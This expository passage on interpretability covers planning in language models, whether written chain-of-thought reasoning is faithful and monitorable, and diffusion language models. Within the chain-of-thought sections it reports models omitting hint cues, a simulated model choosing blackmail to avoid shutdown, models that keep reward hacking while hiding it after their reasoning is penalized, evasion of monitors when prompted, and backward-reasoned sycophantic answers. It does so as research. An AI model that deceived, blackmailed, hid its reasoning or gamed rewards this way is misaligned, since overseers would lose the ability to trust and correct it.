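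Pre-caching also doesn't have to make future words easy to read from a model's activations. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the activations of Google's open model Gemma 2. Features that seemed to come from pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that serve the next token. The paper presents this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result is good evidence about why future tokens can be predicted, but weaker evidence against pre-caching itself, since a model can store information, like the sines, that is useful later but doesn't identify any coming word.

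### How far ahead can one activation be read?

GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the activation at "in" already encodes "York" as well as "New". They copied that activation into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and let GPT-J continue. If the model then wrote "New York", the information must have come from the copied activation.

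Ordinary prompts did not draw out this information very well, so they also trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors to do it. With this prompt, they recovered the second token ahead more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used how often tokens follow one another in a large collection of text. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token was highest in the last layer. Accuracy also rose with the probability GPT-J assigned to its next token, from 26% when that probability was below .3 to 95% when it was above .9. For names of several tokens, accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% for the second, third and fourth tokens ahead.

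Two features of the test inflate these figures. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text. They also used teacher forcing, so the model had already received "New" when it had to produce "York".

In ordinary text, this kind of foresight seems to fade quickly. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three larger open models to predict the tokens the models would write next. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

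### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known evidence for planning is an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line about the carrot and used an attribution graph to trace why it ended the next line with "rabbit". They had expected to find improvisation. Instead, the graph led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

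1. At "it", the end of the first line, features for the sound of the rhyme became active.
2. At the line break, these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The candidate features later raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

The researchers then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. They repeated this at each position in turn, and only the intervention at the line break affected the last word.

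A plan should also affect the words leading up to the planned one, and in this case it did. The "rabbit" features helped activate features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which needs no comparison. Adding features for a new word could change the whole line. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

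In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time, even though that word often didn't rhyme. This shows that the model can write toward a word that someone adds, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model picks one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their set of features was incomplete or the model doesn't always plan. The test of each position in turn used a single poem, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it on the same model.

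### When does a readable future word count as a plan?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though this task needs no planning. They therefore say a model plans only if an activation that represents a later word causes the model both to write that word ("forward planning") and to write words that prepare for it ("backward planning").

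In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would satisfy the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whether or not it had the answer.

*Future Lens* meets neither condition. It moved a GPT-J activation into a different prompt, which shows what can be extracted from the activation, but it did not test how GPT-J uses that activation in the original text. The couplet experiment meets both conditions, at least for the examples that Anthropic published.

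Activations can also contain information about words that the model never writes. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites evidence that models preserve information about correct continuations they don't use, but warns that this has several possible explanations. The model may have computed where each option leads. Or it may represent only the current situation, as a model of a board game represents the position of the pieces, and the probe may compute the continuations from that.

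### "An" before "accountant"

The shortest plan one can test is one word ahead. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

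In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features for writing "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed made it more likely. The effect became much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the intermediate step matters and the "accountant" direction is not just raising the logit of "an" by itself. Models below 14 billion parameters failed a similar test by writing "there are 1 dog", although they could work out that one dog was left.

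Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found similar cases in code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* studied 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. In one, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, which requires writing a comma and then an instruction containing the number 1. When the researchers suppressed features for that "1" before the model wrote the comma, it closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. By their criteria, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11, and the other 36 were unclear. They found no rule that predicted whether it would plan or improvise.

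### Do other models plan their rhymes?

On the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues found no sign of a plan. The features for "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write the word.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a similar conclusion for Qwen3. Near the end of the second line, the model attends back to the end of the first and retrieves the sound for the rhyme. In the larger models, replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme as intended about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words in between also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen also found hints of shorter plans, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night".

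Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, are much more positive. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took the average activation at the end of lines with each rhyme and added a multiple of the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}})$$

In most models, the steered lines ended with the new rhyme about as often as normal lines ended with the right one. This alone is weak evidence of a plan. Steering usually worked at the last word of the first line, so it may have changed only the sound that the model looks up later, and an improvising model would look up that sound too.

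In their second and better test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the rest of the second line was written to lead to a rhyme, the filled-in word should often have that rhyme even without the first line. It did so more often than chance in every model, and steering shifted it to the new rhyme. In one case, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" leads naturally to "light".

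The two studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a steered line fits the new rhyme better than the original line does, and they kept steering the model while it chose the last word. That steering may have hidden a small contribution from the line's earlier words. Weak preparation for the rhyme is therefore probably common, but models of this size rarely build a whole line around a chosen word.

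### Present at the line break, but unused

Ma and Rui made the clearest comparison between the information a model contains and the information it uses. They trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activation at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, and the signal grew with model size in all three families.

Then they patched activations between pairs of prompts with different rhymes, such as a first line ending in "doom" and the same line ending in "dread". If the model uses what the probe finds, copying the line-break activation from the "dread" prompt should make the "doom" poem rhyme with "dread". The table gives the percentage of lines that took on the other prompt's rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

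| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In this model, the information moves there from the rhyme word around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. In the others, the line break probably picks up the sound because it attends to the word just before it, and nothing later depends on that copy. Someone using only the probes would have concluded that all of these models plan ahead.

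These results come from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 67% and 1% or 2% is too large to be chance. Model size can't fully explain it, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. The test also measured only the final rhyme. A model that keeps reading the rhyme word throughout the second line could still choose words that fit the rhyme without storing a plan at the line break.

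Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result on four small models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In 703 of 720 lines, changing features at the line break put the added word first and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing the whole activation at the line break changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

Jacopin also found that changes worked best right before the rhyme, and that this was partly true even of random features, because a change there acts directly on the next word. Steering can therefore work at a position even if the model didn't make its choice there. This objection is weaker for the Claude experiment, where the effective position was several words before the rhyme. Jacopin treats his result as a limit on how far Anthropic's finding extends, not a refutation.

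### Why planning might depend on training

Ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage planning. As Hanna and Ameisen note, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" incurs a slightly higher loss on the article, but the training text then supplies the correct "an". The model never has to finish a sentence that it has started badly. In reinforcement learning on its own text, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

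Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, which is some evidence that later training matters. The instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B improvised on 11 programming tasks and planned on 13. The base version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the planned ones. It often planned too, but toward the wrong token. On a task that required sorting digits, it planned toward "max" and never sorted them.

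None of these studies tested planning in GPT-3, GPT-4 or their successors. OpenAI's gpt-oss models would be a good place to start, since their weights are public and OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

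## Does the reasoning a model writes out explain its answer?

A model can work through a problem in writing before it answers, producing text that engineers call a chain of thought. Because anyone can read the steps, this text seems to remove the need for the probes, patches and many runs it takes to find out, for example, whether a model chose a rhyme in advance. Writing one token at a time makes most explanations harder, but it also gives readers these steps, which encoder models don't provide. A BERT classifier, for instance, returns a label after a single pass.

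Reading the steps explains the answer only if the model used them to get there and left out nothing important.

### Why writing helps a model calculate

Take the problem ((3 × 4 + 5) × 2 − 6) / 7. The operations have to happen in order, and their results are 12, 17, 34, 28 and 4. Suppose a model's layers can do at most two operations in a row before it has to pick a token. If it must answer at once, it gets as far as 17 and has to guess. If it can write, three passes are enough:

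| Pass | Latest text available | Computes | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The problem | 12, then 17 | 17 |
| 2 | "17" | 34, then 28 | 28 |
| 3 | "28" | 4 | 4 |

Real models don't have a fixed limit of two operations, but they do have a fixed number of layers. Stored keys and values only pass information upward, so no calculation in GPT-2 small can go through more than 12 layers in sequence before the first written token, however long the prompt is. A written token starts again at the bottom. If the model writes *m* tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain is:

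$$12\,(m + 1) \text{ layers}$$

If a 12-layer model writes ten tokens before its answer, the computation behind the answer can run through up to 132 layers in sequence instead of 12. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for arithmetic. Under a standard assumption about computational complexity, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly answer arithmetic problems unless its size grows extremely fast with the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the steps.

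### What the text leaves out

A token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits. At the same position, GPT-2 small stores keys and values totaling 18,432 numbers, or about 295,000 bits at 16 bits each. The model probably uses only a fraction of that capacity, but it has ample room for intermediate results that never appear in the text. In the example above, the first pass computes 12 on the way to 17, so the stored activations may contain 12 even though the model writes only "17".

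Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on competition math without letting it write any steps, and it got 77.1% right. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of the question raised its score by 12.4 points. The numbers were unrelated to the problem, but each one gave the network another position at which to compute something that later positions could use. Because the numbers were all in the prompt, they allowed more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of them. On a numerical strategy test, however, adding ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

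The benefit of writing filler text in place of reasoning seems to be fairly new. When Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had Google's LaMDA model write dots instead of reasoning, it did no better than when it answered directly.

### From GPT-3's worked examples to a suggested answer

Wei and colleagues popularized the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its steps written out, and the model continued in the same style. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a later version of the largest GPT-3 improved from 15.6% to 46.9%, while three smaller versions got worse. On SVAMP, whose problems mostly take one step, the largest model gained only about three points, which fits the idea that writing out the steps helps when a problem needs many of them.

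The same experiments gave some evidence that the steps matter. The benefit disappeared when LaMDA wrote its reasoning after the answer instead of before. Wei and colleagues also read 50 of its correct solutions and found valid reasoning in all but two, though that reasoning isn't necessarily what produced the answers.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 sets of difficult tasks, and changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect a careful reasoner. In one version, a line from the user suggested an answer. In the other, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". They looked at questions where the prompt favored a wrong answer, so a fall in accuracy meant that the change had swayed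 the model.

"Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Turpin et al., 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing a cue that favored one answer, such as example questions whose correct answer was always (A). When the cue favored a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The study then examined 426 explanations that supported the favored answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

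The explanations changed to fit the answer. In one question, the model had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence about sports. With ordinary examples in the prompt, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and answered correctly. When every example had the answer "(A)", which meant "implausible" in this question, the model wrote that the phrase was uncommon in soccer and probably referred to American football or golf. A reader who saw only the second explanation would think the model made the mistake because it didn't know enough about soccer.

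This design is persuasive because it doesn't depend on knowing how the model works inside. The cue is the only difference between the prompts, so it must have caused the change in the average result. An explanation that never mentions the cue therefore leaves out a cause. But the test doesn't show that the written steps had no effect. The cue may have led the model to write a bad argument, which then led it to the wrong answer.

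### Explanations written after the answer

People often ask a chatbot to explain an answer it has already given. That explanation can't have contributed to the answer, so it is weaker evidence than reasoning that came first. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it isn't an explanation at all, because the model produces it like any other text, by predicting tokens that suit the request, and has no record of the weights or activations behind the answer. He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. In his example, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real. ChatGPT had invented the case, but it replied that the case was real and that he could find it in legal databases.

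The practical warning is sound, but Sarkar goes too far when he calls it theoretically impossible for an explanation to reflect the process that produced the answer. When a GPT model explains an answer in the same conversation, its attention heads can read the keys and values stored while it worked on that answer, so some information about the process is available. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses it.

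The experiments mostly support his pessimism. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it instead described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method that schools teach.

Admoni and colleagues compared how much each prompt word influenced a model's answer with how much it influenced the model's explanation, collecting five explanations for each answer. On one set of commonsense questions, the rank correlation between the two, measured with LIME, averaged .05 for the worst of the five explanations and .32 for the best. So asking again can produce an explanation that depends on quite different prompt words. The match was about as good for wrong answers as for right ones, so a correct answer is no reason to trust its explanation more.

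### Reasoning models in 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a GPT-type model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Such systems became known as reasoning models. Because their training rewards reasoning that leads to right answers, they might rely on their written reasoning more than GPT-3.5 did.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic repeated the hint test on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in cases where it had changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both rates are far higher than the earlier one in 426, though the questions and hints were different. The reasoning still usually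 left out the hint that had decided the answer.

Claude's reasoning was longer, on average, when it left out the hint, so the omissions didn't save space. Further reinforcement learning at first made Claude acknowledge the hint more often, but the rate then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

A model can copy an answer suggested in a hint without calculating anything, even if the question is very hard, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, instead used clues that a model had to work out before they were useful, such as ones that required several steps of arithmetic. Models that used these clues almost always worked them out in their written reasoning.

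Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind distinguish reasoning as rationalization, where the model could have given the answer without writing out any reasoning, from reasoning as computation, where it needs the text to reach the answer. In the second case, the text has to contain at least some of the real steps.

Reasoning can be informative even if it is incomplete. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used GPT-4o to detect cheating by a reasoning model on programming tasks. It caught 95% of cases of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. Researchers now often study this kind of usefulness, called monitorability, instead of faithfulness. Monitorability is a less demanding standard, because the text can omit much of what the model computed as long as it reveals the behavior the reader is looking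 for.

### Rewriting one sentence

A long chain of thought may contain hundreds of sentences, many of them dead ends or repetition. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much each one matters by having the model write something else in its place:

1. Keep the reasoning up to the sentence under test, and remove that sentence and everything after it.
2. Let the model write a new sentence and continue to a final answer. Do this 100 times.
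3. Discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compare the final answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence.

If *p* is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence and *q* the distribution with a different one, the sentence's importance is:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose 80% of runs with the original sentence end in the right answer, compared with 40% of runs with a different sentence, and all other runs end in the same wrong answer. The original sentence's importance is .8 ln(.8/.4) + .2 ln(.2/.6) ≈ .33. It would be 0 if the two distributions of answers were the same.

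In one example, a model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 at first. It changed course because of a sentence that only proposed converting the number to decimal and working from there. In general, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had more influence than sentences that did calculations. That makes sense, because a model that has settled on a calculation will usually do it much the same way each time.

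Unlike the attribution methods that trace influence through written tokens, resampling needs no access to activations, and the altered text is always something the model might have written. It also accounts for randomness directly by sampling many continuations instead of one. The main drawback is how much text the model has to generate. A solution of 20,000 tokens, about what gpt-oss-20b writes for a competition math problem, might have 1,000 sentences. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence, with an average length of 10,000 tokens, would take a billion tokens.

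A sentence may also look unimportant because the model makes the same point again later. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever the removed idea came back. They tested this on a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The reasoning included prominent statements about self-preservation, which a reader would probably have taken as the motive, but removing them had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

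They also studied reasoning that never mentioned a hint. The hint seemed to make many sentences slightly more favorable to the hinted answer, with no single decisive step. Each sentence could be part of the calculation even though the text as a whole omitted the reason the calculation favored that answer. Resampling measures how a sentence affects the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that sentence.

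### GPT-6 Astra writes less of what matters

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial" decrease across most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone don't explain it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. According to the news site Forkast, a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

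In the most worrying tests, OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, and it sometimes succeeded. These tests don't show how often Astra would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides encoded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did. If the system that raised those flags relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

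Astra can also do much more without writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares it with GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks, with written reasoning switched off. In 31 of them the answer is a single token, which leaves no room for steps. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
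| Graduate-level science questions | 64 | 89 |
| Competition math | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

The study sums this up as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's was 3 minutes. Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for math alone. It is much clearer that the horizon grew than by how much, because the study had too few long tasks to measure it precisely. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary ones, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that it would fail them all. Without these, the best estimate was 2.5 hours. When they instead dropped the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered, the estimate was 9 minutes.

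One possible reason is a change in design. Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which generally means sending activations through the same layers several times before choosing a token. GPT-2 small is limited to 12 layers of computation per written token because each layer runs once. A network that repeats its layers could do a longer calculation in sequence without writing any of it. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention this technique, so Forkast's report needs confirmation.

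Anthropic has found the same trend in Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. This is one of Lindsey's reasons for changing his team's research plans. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards against misuse in Fable. The finding should therefore also apply to Fable, the version that anyone can use.

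### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also remove information from the text while the behavior continues. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, called reward hacks, earn a good grade without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

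| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking, in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions showed more signs of cheating, even though its reasoning made it look as if it was cheating much less. The share of hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by less than the 61% suggests, from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of 28%, so the model often still disclosed a shortcut but used fewer of the telltale words.

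The penalty was probably the cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. The run with the penalty was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and most hacks were still visible at the end. But Baker and colleagues had seen the same effect at OpenAI in 2025, when a model penalized for suspicious reasoning kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Google cites its own accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

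A developer can also miss such changes because it has no test for them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but the benchmark that revealed this didn't exist when Google released the model.

### When is written reasoning good evidence?

People who find written reasoning useful and people who distrust it are often talking about different tasks. Models wrote out the calculations they needed to use METR's clues, but didn't mention Turpin's cues, which required no calculation. Both results are what one would expect if a model writes down mainly what it needs for the answer.

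One simple check is to run the model on the same kind of task without written reasoning and see whether it still succeeds. Astra gets 100% on chains of lookups this way, so when it does write out such a chain, its answer may not depend on the text. It gets only 31% on sudoku, so a correct solution that comes with written steps is more likely to depend on them. Rewriting a step and seeing whether the answer changes provides stronger evidence.

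The check gives less reassurance with each generation of models. In 2022 the largest GPT-3 needed to write out steps to solve most grade-school word problems, while Astra solves 97% of a similar set without doing so. Readers can therefore count on seeing a model's work only on increasingly long and hard tasks.

People disagree about how much this matters for safety. In the discussion of Astra's time horizon, one reader argued that even four minutes' worth of unwritten planning is enough for a person to form harmful intentions, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little to plan an ambitious project under good monitoring, but found the trend extremely worrying. The horizon doesn't measure planning time, though, because a person may spend half an hour looking up an answer that a model simply recalls. Astra's poor scores on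 sudoku and KenKen suggest that its ability to search through many possibilities without writing is still limited.

Even when a model needs its written steps, they can mislead readers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and told it they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the 4. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backward, choosing 0.8 because it would give the user's answer. The steps looked like an ordinary calculation, so a reader would have needed to check the cosine or look inside the network to notice a problem. Tools that translate activations into text may make it quicker to look inside, though their output can also be wrong.

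## Do the difficulties remain when text is not written left to right?

GPT models generate text from left to right with a causal mask, so it is hard to tell whether a given difficulty comes from generating text or from the order and the mask. Masked diffusion language models help separate these causes because they generate text, as GPT models do, but each position attends to the whole text, as in BERT.

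Their training also resembles BERT's, except that the share of hidden tokens varies. For each passage $x_0$, the training procedure draws a rate *t* between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a blank with probability *t*. The model has to predict the originals from the damaged copy $x_t$:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{blanks}} \log p(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

BERT's training hides only 15% of the tokens. A diffusion model also practices with nearly everything hidden, so it can start an answer from nothing but blanks. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that this amounts to training on a vast number of token orders, of which left-to-right is just one. To write, the model goes through several rounds:

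1. It predicts a token for every blank.
2. A selection rule keeps some of these tokens, usually the most probable ones.
3. The other positions stay blank, and the model runs again on the partly filled text.

If two blanks follow "So long and thanks for", a model that doesn't write left to right could fill the second with "the" before choosing "all" for the first.

Most of the difficulties with GPT models also apply to diffusion models. A 300-token answer still needs 300 sets of attribution scores, tokens that the model has filled in become inputs, and random choices can still change the text. Diffusion models also produce more activations to inspect, because they normally recompute every position in every round, while GPT-2 computes the activations at each position once and stores them. If a diffusion model writes a 256-token answer at one token per round, each layer produces 256 × 256 =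 65,536 lists of numbers for the answer, compared with about 256 in a GPT model.

Attention also tends to pile up on an uninformative token in models without a causal mask. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found this in three diffusion models in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, attention tends to collect on punctuation and spaces, and the position where it collects often moves between rounds. An attention map can therefore be misleading at different positions in different rounds.

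### Models converted from left-to-right writing

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two left-to-right models with diffusion models made from them by further training. The pairs were Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. For each task, they ranked the connections between components with the refined version of edge attribution patching and kept the top 1,000. They then calculated how deep in the network these connections were centered:

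$$\text{center} = \frac{\sum_l l\, A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

Here $A_l$ is the total attribution of the components in layer *l*. If layer 2 has a total of 3 and layer 10 a total of 1, the center is (2 × 3 + 10 × 1) / 4 = 4.

Two of the four tasks, choosing between two names and continuing with a later year, depend mainly on earlier text. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 handles the choice between names. In the other two tasks, filling a gap in a sentence and solving an arithmetic puzzle, the right token also depends on what comes after it. An example of such a puzzle is making 24 from 4, 6 and 8, which can be solved by writing "6 * (8 - 4)".

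| Task | Center, Qwen → Dream | Center, LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | Connections in common, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 | About 320 and 160 |
| Later year | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 | About 450 and 100 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 | About 16 and 60 |
| Filling a gap | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 | About 370 and 35 |

In the task with two names, the computation did not move to earlier layers. This makes sense because the diffusion model only had to fill one blank at the end of the sentence, in one round, which is nearly the task the original model had learned. On the puzzle, almost nothing of the old circuit remained among the top connections, and the early layers did matter. Disabling the early components that the method had picked out cut a diffusion model's accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while disabling random or later components left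 it at 89.4%.

The size of the shift is less certain. Kong and colleagues analyzed only examples that both models in a pair had solved, about a fifth of the full set for the puzzle. Dream solved 48% of the puzzles and Qwen 24%, so the analysis leaves out many of the cases where diffusion helped. The gap-filling result also seems fragile. Dream's center was 3.8 in the main analysis, which used three rounds, but about 10.6 when Kong and colleagues repeated the test with two or four rounds.

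Components also looked less specialized after the conversion. Using the logit lens, Kong and colleagues measured how far a component's top word stood out from the alternatives. On the task with years, the figure was 3.1 for Qwen and 0.09 for Dream. LLaMA's components were less sharp than Qwen's to begin with. If specialization falls this much, a list of named components would explain less of a diffusion model. But the logit lens is not always reliable, and Kong and colleagues treat these readings only as a diagnostic.

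They also warn that the conversion changed the training objective, the generation method and the training data all at once. The study therefore can't show how much of the differences is due to giving up left-to-right writing.

### Induction heads in both directions

For a cleaner comparison, *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) trained both kinds of model from scratch on the same data. The models were small and attention-only, with one to three layers, and differed only in their attention mask and training objective. The researchers tested each model on a string of random tokens followed by a copy of itself, and measured how much the repetition raised the log-probability of the correct token.

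In a GPT model, an induction head starts from the current word and looks for an earlier occurrence of it. A blank is the same whatever word belongs there, so the diffusion model needs another way to search:

1. In the first layer, one head copies the token to the left of the blank into the residual stream, and another copies the token to the right.
2. In the second layer, induction heads look for a position elsewhere with the same neighbors and copy the token they find there.

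This worked equally well whether the other copy came earlier or later in the text. With both sides of the blank visible, the two-layer diffusion models scored 4.39, compared with 3.46 for the left-to-right models. When the nearby tokens on the right were hidden, the diffusion models scored only 2.23. Their advantage therefore comes from seeing more text rather than from a better mechanism.

For induction at least, diffusion changes the explanation only moderately. The parts are familiar, but there are two routes to trace instead of one. Catruna and Radoi also found that the diffusion models computed what share of the whole text was blank, and became less certain as that share grew, even if the words near the blank being filled stayed the same. This has no obvious counterpart in GPT models, and an explanation of a word's probability has to include it.

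### Facts without a causal mask

In GPT-2 XL, the activations at the end of "The Space Needle" can't depend on the question that follows, which makes causal tracing easier to interpret. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) repeated the tracing on LLaDA and Dream. The main site was the same as in left-to-right models, the lower and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model gave with similar confidence.

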